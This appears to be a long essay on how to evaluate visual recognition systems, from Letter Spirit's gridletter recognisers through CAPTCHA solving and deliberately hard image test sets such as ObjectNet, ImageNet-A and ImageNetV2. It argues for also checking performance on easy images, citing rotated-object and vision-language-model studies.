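This is easy to miss in the overall score because "o" is only one of 26 letters. On a test with equal numbers of each letter, missing every "o" lowers the score by 3.8 percentage points. The drop would be about twice as large on a page of ordinary English, where "o" makes up about 7.5% of the letters, and DumRec would get "of", "to" and "you" wrong every time. The result shows that a program can beat its rivals on a varied set of stylised letters and still fail completely on one of the simplest letters in the alphabet. It doesn't prove that DumRec would fail on a perfectly plain "o", because some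 of the "o"s in the test were probably strange.

The choice of settings may also have affected the scores. McGraw and Drasin set DumRec's weights by hand and don't say which letters they looked at as they did. For NetRec, they tried many combinations of learning rate and network size, some of them on what they call their experimental test set, before choosing the one used in the comparison. If those letters overlapped with the final test, NetRec's score is somewhat inflated. Fewer than four points separate first from last, so even a small advantage could change the order.

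McGraw and Drasin didn't overstate their results. They judged that even DumRec made far too many mistakes to be used in Letter Spirit.

#### The Examiner and its human rivals

The project's own recogniser, the Examiner, represents each letter as a set of roles. The roles for a "b", for example, are a post on the left and a bowl attached to its right. *Emergent Letter Perception* (McGraw and Hofstadter, 1996) describes how the program groups the lines of a letter into parts, tests how well each part fills a role and looks for a letter whose roles are all filled. Many of these steps involve chance, so the program can give different answers for the same letter.

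McGraw and Hofstadter's main demonstration is much easier to judge than Fukushima's. They took 88 versions of "a" from a published illustration and ran the Examiner at least ten times on each. They printed all 88 in a bull's-eye, with the ones it always got right in the centre and the ones it never got right outside the outermost ring. Their own research group had assembled the letters, so the builders still chose the examples, but readers can see every failure. Most of the letters outside the ring are borderline examples of an "a", though McGraw and Hofstadter admit that a few exceptions disappointed them.

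The builders also needed to know how well people recognise such letters. For *Letter Perception*, McGraw, Rehling and Goldstone (1994) asked 35 people at Indiana University to name gridletters in 17,983 trials. One set had 389 letters meant to be good, central examples. The other consisted of six complete gridfonts, ranging from fairly normal to very eccentric. The second set was hard for people as well as for programs. People named 68.7% of its letters correctly, compared with 90.1% of the first set, and took nearly twice as long. On Bowtie, the most difficult gridfont, they got only 52.1% right.

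McGraw and Hofstadter compared the Examiner with the same people, averaging the scores letter by letter, which gives somewhat lower human figures. On the stylised gridfonts, people got about 65% right and the Examiner about 51%. On the normal letters, the Examiner got about 94% and people about 85%. Some of the human errors on normal letters were presumably typing slips, since the instructions asked for prompt answers. Still, someone who judged both only by the stylised letters would have wrongly expected people to do better on the normal ones.

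The researchers cared more about whether the Examiner made the same mistakes as people than about its accuracy. They found a correlation of 0.95 between its mistakes and people's on the normal letters and 0.73 on the stylised ones. If people often read a certain "v" as a "u", a good model of human perception should do so too, but an office that processes forms needs it read as a "v". McGraw's thesis reports that the Examiner resembled people more closely than DumRec and NetRec did, but the group had built both of those systems to compete with it, and McGraw calls them rudimentary.

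#### Failures on easy letters

John Rehling, another doctoral student on the project, later revised the Examiner, mainly to make it faster while keeping it a good model of human performance. He ran it ten times on each letter in 23 gridfonts, and *Letter Spirit (part two)* (Rehling, 2001) discusses 13 letters that it got wrong, with the reason for each.

Some of these are hard to call errors. The program read the "g" of one gridfont as a "y", and Rehling thought many people would read it the same way. The "correct" label is just the letter the designer intended. Recognising other letters takes an ability that the program doesn't have. It never recognised any letter of a gridfont called Three-D, whose letters look like solid objects seen at an angle.

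The "b" of a gridfont called Slant is more worrying. Rehling says that to the human eye it suggests nothing but a "b", yet the Examiner almost always called it a "d". The program begins with a quick guess based on the letter's overall appearance, and a loose end at the upper right of this one suggests a "d". It then divides the letter into parts to suit that guess. The parts make a rather odd "d", but one within the program's limits, so it stops without trying "b". Rehling calls this tunnel vision, since the program returns the first acceptable answer it reaches, even if a better one exists. Two changes would probably have fixed the error, but he left them out because they would have slowed the program on other letters, and designing one alphabet requires hundreds of runs of the Examiner.

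A second case shows how a fix can cause new errors. The Examiner read Bowtie's "o" as an "a" every time, because the "o" has a small decorative spur and the program has to assign a role to every line. A person ignores the spur. But if the program could ignore spare lines, it could also ignore the crossbar of a "t" and read it as an "l".

These examples count against inferring that a program can read plain letters because it can read bizarre ones. They don't give an error rate, because Rehling picked the 13 letters to represent every kind of trouble the Examiner had. Failures picked by a builder are no more representative than successes picked the same way, and a reader who took these letters as typical would greatly underestimate the program.

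### Vicarious and distorted text

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. For years the usual kind was a string of warped, crowded letters that a visitor had to type. The designers chose distortions that people could read but programs of the time couldn't, so a program that solved the puzzles seemed to see as people do.

In October 2013 Vicarious, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others with success rates of up to 90%. The company presented this as passing a first Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. It released a video but no scientific paper, so outsiders couldn't learn how many puzzles it had tried or how it had chosen them. Because 90% was the highest success rate, readers also couldn't tell from it how low the others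 were.

The paper, published in *Science* four years later, reported that the system solved 66.6% of puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. These rates are lower than the 2013 headline figure but far more useful, because there is one for each kind of puzzle. The researchers inferred that their design generalises well from little training data. They had better grounds for this than the CAPTCHA results alone, because they also tested the system on words in photographs of real scenes, where it beat neural networks trained on about 300 times as much data.

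Whether 66.6% is a good score depends on what the program is for. Security researchers usually consider a CAPTCHA broken once a program can solve 1% of the puzzles, because an attacker can try again after a failure. The system far exceeded that threshold. It read single characters in reCAPTCHA with 94.3% accuracy, and at that rate it would read a seven-letter string correctly about two times in three (0.943⁷ ≈ 0.66). A business that used it to read customers' names from equally distorted text would get about a third of seven-letter names wrong.

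## Test sets made difficult on purpose

CAPTCHA designers made their images difficult in order to keep programs out. Researchers also build difficult test sets, usually because they doubt that a high score on an easier one means much.

### The case for hard tests

Caltech101 was a popular test in the mid-2000s. It had 9,144 photographs sorted into 101 kinds of object plus a background category. Guessing would score under 1%, and the best systems had passed 60%. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, showed that a system could match those scores without solving the main problem of recognition, which is that an object produces a different image whenever it moves, turns or changes distance.

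A deliberately simple model used 96 filters, each of which responds to edges of one orientation and one degree of fineness, much like cells in V1, the first area of the brain's visual cortex. A standard classifier then learned to assign labels from the filters' output. Nothing in the model was designed to cope with changes in position, size or pose. It still scored 61% with 15 training examples per category and 67% with 30, as good as or better than five leading systems.

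The researchers then tested the model on a task that sounds much easier, telling cars from planes. They rendered images from three-dimensional computer models so they could control how much position, size and pose varied. As the variation grew, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Raising the number of training images from 100 to 1,530 per category hardly helped.

The simple model had done well on Caltech101 because of how people take photographs. *Computer vision may not be as good as thought* (2008) explains that photographers tend to centre an object and prefer certain views of it. The backgrounds in Caltech101 also tended to correlate with the object's category. Without the harder test, nobody could have known how much of a 60% score came from these regularities.

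*A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation* later used the simple model as a baseline that any promising system should at least beat. It treats the model's score on a test set as a lower bound on the trivial regularity in that set.

A test so hard that every model fails gives little guidance about which approach is promising. Pinto and colleagues liked artificial images because a researcher can increase the variation gradually as models improve.

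### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to real photographs in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph household objects at home. Each worker received randomly chosen instructions on a phone: which of four rooms to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. Many of the rejected ones were pictures of screens, taken by workers who didn't have the object.

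ObjectNet has 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs. Seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary check. The photographs are easy in some ways, since most objects are near the centre and little obstructs them.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, replied that part of the drop came from a change in the task. Most ImageNet photographs show one object in close-up, while an ObjectNet photograph may show a cluttered room, so a network has to find the right object as well as name it. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the networks only what was inside. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than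 in Borji's own runs on the full photographs, which had scored lower than the original ones. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap still remained between ObjectNet and ImageNet.

Which figure matters depends on how the system will be used. Whoever drew the boxes already knew where the object was. A phone app that names whatever its owner points at has no such help, while a camera above a conveyor belt may not need it if only one item is in view at a time.

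Barbu and colleagues also tried to show how much each kind of variation contributed. For one network, they found accuracy gaps of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. But they ranked the rooms from best to worst separately for each category before averaging, which produces a gap even if rooms make no difference. If the network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, its average on ObjectNet, and each category had about 41 photographs per room, the best of the four rooms would beat the worst by about 15 points by chance. The chance gap is somewhat smaller if accuracy differs between categories, but this breakdown is still weak evidence about rooms. Ollikka and colleagues' comparison of upright and rotated objects is better evidence that pose matters.

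The overall drop doesn't depend on this ranking. But it doesn't predict how much a household robot's accuracy would drop, because homes don't contain equal numbers of upright and upside-down kettles.

### Photographs that one model got wrong

While ObjectNet's builders chose the conditions and accepted whatever difficulty resulted, Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs in ImageNet-A by their effect on a model. They ran two versions of a widely used network, ResNet-50, on ten crops of each candidate photograph. They discarded the photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, so that none dominated, and picked clear photographs by hand.

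Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the cap left 1,452, and the final set has 80, about one in a thousand of the originals. A network's score on those 80 therefore does not estimate how often it recognises dragonflies. Hendrycks and colleagues report that typical networks score 90% or more on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 categories.

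The rule also determines which models score poorly. The test set contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so a low score for ResNet-50 is expected. A newly trained copy of it scored 2.2%. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is far less accurate on ordinary photographs, scored about the same, at 1.8%.

ImageNet-A contains no photographs that the filtering networks classified correctly, so a model that scored 95% on it might still fail on some photographs that those networks got right.

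### How screening made ImageNetV2 harder

A test set can also become harder by accident. Benjamin Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether years of work on the same ImageNet test photographs had made scores misleadingly high. They built a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how Recht's group had screened the photographs.

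ImageNet's builders showed candidate photographs to paid annotators and asked which ones contained a given object. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of annotators who selected it. Networks do worse on photographs with low selection frequencies, so Recht and colleagues tried to match the distribution of selection frequencies in their new test set to ImageNet's. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photographs had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, they drew four of their ten new goldfish photographs from candidates in that range.

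About ten annotators judged each photograph, so each measured frequency was a noisy estimate. The noise matters because ImageNet's photographs had already passed one screening and the new candidates, from the photo site Flickr, had not.

Suppose every photograph is either clear, so that 90% of annotators would select it, or doubtful, so that 50% would. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's photographs are clear but only half of Flickr's are. A photograph that eight out of ten annotators selected then has a 97.5% chance of being clear if it comes from ImageNet, but an 82% chance if it comes from Flickr. Photographs with an observed selection frequency of 0.8 therefore have an average true frequency of 0.89 in ImageNet and 0.83 in Flickr. As a result, a new set drawn from Flickr to match ImageNet's observed frequencies will contain more doubtful photographs than ImageNet does.

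More annotators reduce the problem. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching produces a mixture in which

share that still resembles the unscreened pool = c / (n + c)

where n is the number of annotators per photograph and c depends on how selection frequencies are spread in the pool. If c is 4, ten annotators leave 29% of the new set like the unscreened pool, and 40 annotators leave 9%.

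Recht's group could not have noticed this from their own averages, which were 73% for the new set and 71% for ImageNet, because they had used the same readings to choose the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to a fair coin that happens to land heads ten times in a row. It looks like a two-headed coin until somebody flips it again. They collected new readings from 40 annotators per photograph and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They then estimated how networks would have scored if the two sets had truly matched:

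| Method | Remaining gap in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweight the new photographs using the 40 readings | 5.7 points |
| Also estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one annotator at a time | 4.6 points |
| Model the true selection frequencies directly | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

On the last estimate, screening explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The last two methods rest on different assumptions but produce similar estimates, which gives some support to both. Recht's original data also fit the explanation, since the gap grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues matched the sets with five annotators instead of ten. The remaining 3.6 points may come from overfitting to the old test set or from some other difference between the photographs.

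A difference of 4.5 points in how readily annotators accepted the photographs lowered networks' accuracy by about eight points. Before blaming a score drop on viewpoint, weather or style, researchers should check that both sets went through the same screening.

### The hardest of 40,320 pairings

Two studies from November 2026 search for difficult images more systematically. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut eight kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and airplanes, out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background, such as sky, sea and buildings. Each pairing gives every kind of object its own kind of background, so there are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible pairings.

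Li split 40 networks trained on ImageNet into two halves of similar ability. Li chose the pairing of objects and backgrounds on which the first half had the lowest average accuracy, then tested the second half on that pairing and on 200 random ones. Because pasting can itself cause errors, Li also pasted each object back onto its own background and excluded any network whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800.

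When many options are tested, the one with the lowest score usually looks harder than it is. If 100 pairings all had a true accuracy of 50% and each was tested on its own 800 images, the lowest score would be about 45.6% on average, purely by chance. A report that called that pairing the hardest would be describing a drop of more than four points that would vanish on new images.

Li's first result had this weakness. On the photographs used for the search, the hardest pairing lowered the held-out networks' accuracy from 49.8% to 42.4%, a drop of 7.4 points. If Li had picked the pairing in advance, the data would support a drop of at least 5.2 points. To allow for the search, Li redrew the photographs at random 2,000 times and each time recorded the largest amount by which any pairing fell short of its original drop. After this correction, the data supported a drop of only 1.3 points, below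 the 3 points Li had set as the smallest drop worth counting. Holding back half the networks had not been enough, because both halves were tested on the same photographs. If the sea photographs behind the trucks happened to be unusually confusing, they could lower the accuracy of both halves.

Li then repeated the test on 1,600 new photographs. Among the 14 held-out networks that passed the pasting check, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest one. The lower bound on the drop is 4.2 points, and it needs no correction for the search because the search did not use the new photographs. The average drop for these networks differed by less than a tenth of a point between the two sets of photographs, so luck contributed very little to the first result.

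Most of the drop came from two combinations. On the new photographs, accuracy was 23 points lower for airplanes on buildings than for airplanes on random backgrounds, and 14 points lower for trucks on the sea. When Li removed those objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining combination lowered accuracy by about 3 points, with a lower bound of 0.6.

In the photo collection that Li used, buildings appear in 37% of the pictures of airplanes, and the sea appears in only 2% of the pictures of trucks. An airport operator should worry about the first combination, but very few users need to worry about the second. Even for the airport operator, a pasted airplane in front of a wall may not be much like a parked one in front of a terminal.

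### Images generated to be difficult

In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) generate new images instead of searching through existing ones. They aim for images that differ visibly from a standard test set without becoming a completely different kind of picture.

One program for building difficult test sets starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes ten edits, each of which adds another object, changes the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting. A second language model scores how predictable each new caption is as text, and the program discards the improbable ones. An image generator draws the rest, and an object detector rejects any image in which it can't find a dragonfly. The program keeps the image that produces the largest error in a surrogate model, which researchers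 use to pick hard images for testing other models. That image's caption then goes through two more rounds of edits.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, every other network lost accuracy. In one comparison, four networks averaged 77% after one edit, 49.5% after two and 24% after three. Images with three edits were harder than those in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D. The tested networks averaged 27.1% on ImageNet-A and 22.6% on three-edit images of the same categories. On ImageNet-D, a set of generated images that several surrogates got wrong and that people then checked, they averaged 19.7%, compared with 11.8% on the corresponding three-edit images. Vision-language models also did worse at answering questions about images made in this way.

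These low scores reflect errors by the models only if the labels are right. Seven people checked 699 generated images that the detector had not yet filtered, and their answers matched the detector's on 521. The detector would have rejected 99 images that did contain the object and passed 79 that didn't. It would have passed at most 600 images in total, so at least 13% of the images it passed lacked the object named in the label.

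The next step could make this worse. The program keeps the candidate image that produces the largest error, and an image labelled "dragonfly" with no dragonfly in it will tend to produce a large error in any model. If each of five candidates has a 13% chance of lacking the object, at least one will lack it about half the time. The people in the study judged a uniform sample of images rather than the hardest ones, so the share of bad labels among the hardest could be well above 13%.

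Some correct answers may also count as errors. Adding a hot-air balloon was the edit that most often ranked hardest across the surrogates, and adding a telephone booth was also in the top five. ImageNet has categories for balloons and pay phones. If a network labels a picture of a dog under a balloon as "balloon", it has correctly named an object in the picture, but the answer is marked wrong.

Sivakumar and colleagues ruled out the possibility that networks simply do badly on generated images. On images generated from the unedited captions, the networks scored about as well as on real photographs, or better. This control doesn't show whether images generated from the edited captions match their labels, because an image generator is more likely to leave out the dragonfly when the caption also mentions several other things.

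The images are also less plausible than one would expect from the method. In the researchers' example, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup in front of a pond, with tiny planets orbiting it. The text filter measures only whether a caption reads like normal English, and this one does. A failure on this image may show that a network relies too much on the background, but it is very weak evidence of how often the network will fail on photographs of dragonflies.

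### Shared difficulty and unfair rankings

Images that are hard for one model are often hard for others. Vision transformers are built differently from ResNet-50, yet Hendrycks and colleagues found that a large one scored only 28.2% on ImageNet-A. Sivakumar and colleagues tried six surrogates and found that they often selected the same edits. When all six selected the version with a hot-air balloon as the hardest, three models that had not been surrogates scored 11.9 points lower on it than on the other versions. Li's result on held-out networks also supports this.

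A test can be hard for every model and still be unfair to some of them. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and 50 of those errors are on the same images. A test made from A's 100 errors gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 50%. Both scores are far below the models' usual 90%, so the difficulty transfers from A to B. But the test ranks B far ahead of A, although the two are equally accurate on the original images. A test made from B's errors would reverse the order.

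Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this pattern in tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models to filter four test sets. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal representation of the examples and removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples. No model rose in rank on the set it had filtered, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

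The rankings also changed with the choice of filter for reasons unrelated to this handicap. On one task with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After the strongest model had filtered it, none scored above 45%, not far from the 33% expected from guessing. With scores this close, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. Stronger filters also left a larger share of examples whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. Filtering with several models might make a test fairer, but Phang and colleagues point out that it would still favour examples with disputed labels.

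Their evidence comes from text, and the only comparable result here on images is more encouraging. On the new photographs, Li found 79 pairs of networks in which one was reliably ahead across all combinations of object and background. None of these orderings reliably reversed on the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds. The two studies are compatible, because Li chose that pairing using the combined results of twenty networks, and chose backgrounds for whole categories rather than selecting single images. Accuracy also stayed well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight labels, so real differences could still show. However, Li's criterion for a reversal was strict and may have missed smaller changes in order.

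### What to record about a hard test set

Builders often publish a hard test set with a list of scores and a few striking images. To interpret the scores, a reader also needs to know:

- **Source and selection.** Where did the candidates come from, and how many did each step remove?
- **Models used in the selection.** The builder should name them and mark their scores, and those of close relatives, as not comparable with the rest. Phang and colleagues advise against using such a model to measure how hard the test is.
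- **Separation of choosing and measuring.** If the builder searched for the hardest condition, the reported score should come from new images as well as new models.
- **Human performance.** This should come from people who saw the final images, with a note of how long they could look and whether they had practised. For ImageNet-A, the estimate of 90% comes from the graduate students who worked on the collection.
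- **Label errors among the selected images.** An error rate for the original pool can be far too low, because selection for difficulty also selects for wrong labels.
- **Preparation.** Did the system receive the whole photograph or a crop, and could a second object in it count as a correct answer?
- **Comparison scores.** The most useful are a very simple model's score on the hard set and each system's score on ordinary images of the same categories that passed the same screening.

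## Checking easy images as well as hard ones

Most images that a recognition system meets in use are ordinary, so a small difference in accuracy on ordinary images can matter more than a large difference on hard ones. Suppose 99% of the images in some use are easy and 1% are hard. System A gets 80% of the hard images and 99.9% of the easy ones right. System B gets 90% of the hard images and 97% of the easy ones right. In 10,000 images, they make these errors:

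| | 100 hard images | 9,900 easy images | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| System B | 10 | 297 | 307 |

B would make half as many errors as A on any test made up only of hard images. But in use, B fails on about 3.1% of images and A on about 0.3%. B is the better choice only if more than about 22% of the images in use are hard.

Both systems do better on easy images than on hard ones, so both satisfy the premise that ordinary images are no harder than hard ones. A buyer who saw only the scores on hard images would still choose the wrong system. The same thing happened with the 1992 census digits, where the system trained on students' writing beat its rival on messy digits but lost to it on neat ones.

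A short test can easily miss the difference between 97% and 99.9% accuracy. Ollikka and colleagues used 51 upright objects in their comparison of people and networks. A system as accurate as B would label all 51 correctly about 21% of the time (0.97⁵¹ ≈ 0.21). On 1,000 easy images, B would make about 30 errors and A about one.

### Deciding which images are easy

Testers have to decide which images are easy without using the results of the system they are testing. If "easy" means that the system gets the image right, the system will score 100% on easy images however bad it is.

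An alternative is to measure difficulty by how long people take to search an image. *How hard can it be?* (2017) reports how long crowd workers took to decide whether a given kind of object was present in each of 11,540 photographs. These times reflect anything that slows a search, such as clutter or a small object in a corner. Mayo and colleagues instead cropped each photograph around its object and varied how long people could see it, so their measure excludes the difficulty of finding the object. Search time is probably the better guide for a phone app that has to pick out an object in a messy room, and viewing time for a camera that captures one item at a time.

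Agreement among people is cheaper to measure. The tester shows the image to several people and counts how many give the same name. But if they have as long as they like, nearly everybody may get nearly everything right. Ollikka and colleagues' results show how much this can hide. They showed 24 people upright and rotated objects, first briefly and then with no time limit:

| Viewing time | Upright objects named correctly | Rotated objects named correctly |
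| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| No limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |

With no time limit, the rotated objects look as easy as the upright ones. The shorter exposures show that they take people more work.

A third measure is typicality, or how close an image is to the average member of its category. Researchers usually compute it from a network's internal representation of the images, so it partly reflects what is typical for networks. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) measured how similarly 21 vision networks represent each image. The networks agreed more closely on typical images and on those that most networks gave the same label. But this agreement had no significant relation to how easily people can name or recognise what an image shows.

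Ollikka and colleagues found a similar split. They chose their rotated images using a network called EfficientNet, including some it labelled correctly and some it got wrong. Five other networks averaged 80.0% on the images EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. Agreement among other networks is therefore a fair guide to which images will be hard for a new network, but a poor guide to which will be easy for people. A tester looking for errors that would surprise a user needs to ask people to label the images too.

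### The viewing-time study

Mayo and colleagues took 2,500 photographs each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, covering 50 kinds of household object. They recruited 2,647 people online and showed each photograph to 42 of them, seven at each of six durations. A patterned image then replaced the photograph to interrupt further visual processing. Viewers could take as long as they liked to choose a name.

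The researchers dropped 229 photographs because they had wrong labels or bad crops, or because people had seen the same image twice. This left 200,382 trials on 4,771 photographs. Twelve people also repeated the experiment in a laboratory on 200 of the photographs. With ten seconds to look, they were nearly 100% accurate. The online participants scored about ten percentage points lower, probably because they were more distracted.

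Both collections were easy for people, and slightly under 90% of a typical score on them comes from easy images. The spread of difficulty for people was also almost the same in the two collections, although networks do far worse on ObjectNet.

Mayo and colleagues see the shortage of hard images as a fault because it hides how far models are from human ability. This is a bigger problem for measuring progress than for measuring reliability. If 90% of the images in a given use are easy, about 90% of the images in a test for that use should be easy too.

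Most of the networks tested were considerably less accurate on photographs that people needed longer to recognise. This is some of the best evidence for the modest premise, at least for photographs of household objects. But an average over thousands of images can't show whether a system fails on one easy image in 30 or one in 1,000, which was the only difference between systems A and B.

They also compared small and large versions of the same networks. For each version, they measured the gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on ObjectNet, separately for easy and hard images. In most families, the larger versions had a smaller gap on easy images but nearly the same gap on hard ones. The exception was CLIP, a family of networks trained on images paired with captions, whose larger versions had smaller gaps on both.

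This result measures how much accuracy a network loses between ImageNet and ObjectNet, so larger models may still have improved on hard images. For example, a network that improves from 60% to 70% on hard ImageNet photographs and from 40% to 50% on hard ObjectNet ones has gained ten points on both, but its gap is still 20 points. The networks tested date from 2023 or earlier.

The measure is noisy for single photographs. With seven viewers at each duration, four correct answers are enough for a photograph to count as recognised. If 40% of people could recognise a photograph in 17 milliseconds, there would be about a 29% chance that at least four of the seven viewers did, and it would then count as one of the easiest. This matters little when researchers average over thousands of photographs, but more when a tester wants to say that a system failed on an image that everyone finds easy. A stricter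 rule, such as requiring nearly all 42 viewers to be right, would be safer for the tester.

### A procedure for testing easy images

Once people have rated the images, the check itself is simple:

1. Draw a sample of images from the intended use and have people name what they show, under a time limit if possible.
2. Sort the images into groups by difficulty before running the system. Otherwise it is too easy to look at a failure and decide that the image was hard after all.
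3. Run the system and plot its accuracy for each group, with the number of images in each.
4. Count the failures in the group that nearly everyone found easy, and weight each group's error rate by its share of the use population.
5. Look at every failure in the easy group.

The last step matters because failures with a common cause recur. Ten failures on unrelated objects suggest a low background rate of error, but if all ten are photographs of kettles, users can expect the system to fail on every kettle. McGraw and Drasin's letter-reading program DumRec, for example, missed every "o" in its test.

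Sorting images by how difficult people find them also tends to put mislabelled images in the hard groups. If a clear photograph of a kettle is labelled "teapot", most viewers will choose "kettle", their answers will count as errors, and the photograph will look hard. A system's failures in the easy group are more likely to be real errors, because people have already confirmed those labels. Testers should check the labels in the hard groups before concluding that a system is bad at hard images.

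Mayo and colleagues estimate that rating a few hundred images costs a few hundred dollars. A sample that size shows roughly what share of the images is easy, but it is too small to find rare failures. A system that fails on one easy image in 1,000 would make no errors on 300 of them about 74% of the time.

### Objects in unusual poses

Experiments with rotated objects test the second premise quite directly, because the same object can appear in an easy pose and a hard one.

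*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a well-known network from Google, on images of 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. The network labelled 83% of the images correctly when the objects appeared in ordinary views. When the researchers placed each object at random angles and positions, the network was right in only 3.09% of images for the median object. They also found failures after turning an object only eight to ten degrees from a pose that the network had labelled correctly.

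The 3.09% figure makes the problem look worse than it would be on a road. The random positions included some far from the camera, where the object was small and a person might also struggle to recognise it. Real buses are also rarely upside down.

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, ran a similar test on 38 newer networks, using 27,540 images of 17 objects. Every network did worse on unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points. The network with the smallest drop was trained on 300 million images. It still made some errors that a person would be unlikely to make, such as labelling a tank turned by 90 degrees as a shield.

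They also tried changing an object's size and pose together. For most networks, the chance of a correct label was close to the product of the chances for each change alone. A network that is right 85% of the time on rotated objects and 90% of the time on resized ones would be right about 77% of the time on objects that are both. Several changes that each reduce accuracy modestly can together make an image hard to recognise.

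The loss was smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos people had filmed while walking around ordinary objects. The networks scored an average of 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ImageNetV2's photographs of the same kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. The loss may have been smaller because people walking around an object rarely film it from underneath. The videos are probably the better guide for most uses.

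Ollikka and colleagues' later comparison included vision-language models. Each system had to choose between two names:

| | Upright | Rotated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
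| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

These results give limited support to the inference from success on hard images to success on easy ones. No system did well on rotated objects and badly on upright ones, and the two that did worst on rotated objects also did worst on upright ones. The other systems' upright scores differ by at most one image, which is too little to establish which system would make the fewest errors on upright objects in practice.

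But all of these studies selected their objects in a way that weakens their support for the inference. To measure the effect of rotation, the researchers needed objects that networks could recognise to begin with. Ollikka and colleagues kept only objects that EfficientNet labelled correctly when upright. Abbas and Deny required over 90% accuracy from another network on nearly upright views, and Alcorn and colleagues used Inception-v3's answers to help select their 30 objects from about 100. This removed many of the objects that are easy for people but hard for networks even when upright, which partly explains the high upright scores.

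### Simple pictures that vision-language models got wrong

Stronger evidence against the inference comes from images so simple that hardly anyone would think to test them. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven kinds of question about plain shapes, such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, and which letter of a word is circled. The researchers expected people to score 100%. The models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

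The same model counted the crossings between two lines correctly only 75% of the time, though it had scored 94.7% on a test of science diagrams and 90.8% on questions about charts. Somebody who had seen only those two scores would surely have expected it to notice whether two lines cross. GPT-4o beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established tests of complex tasks but scored lower on these simple ones (50% against 58%), a reversal like the one between systems A and B.

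The failures were fairly specific. In an early check, GPT-4o did very well on ordinary eye charts, which show separate symbols. Most of the models improved when the researchers put more space between the shapes, some to nearly 100%. In two small open-source models, a simple classifier could tell whether two circles overlapped with over 99% accuracy, using only the output of the part that processes the image. That part had therefore kept the information needed, but the part that produces language had failed to use it. These details make it easier to predict which other images will cause trouble, such as a crowded wiring diagram.

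In a blog post on the paper, Willison (2024) objects to its title and framing, especially its use of seven mainly geometric tasks to compare the models to a short-sighted or blind person. The objection seems right. A model that can describe a street scene is not blind in any useful sense, and an average over seven chosen tasks is not an error rate for any particular use. But the results still show that success on complicated images doesn't guarantee success on simple ones, because a few clear examples are enough to establish that.

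Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, gave five models 66 pictures of familiar things, such as animals, flags and logos. The models named every one and answered every question about them correctly, including how many legs or stripes they had. The researchers then altered similar pictures, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe. Average counting accuracy fell to 17%, and was about 1% on birds with three legs. Three-quarters of the answers would have been correct for the normal version.

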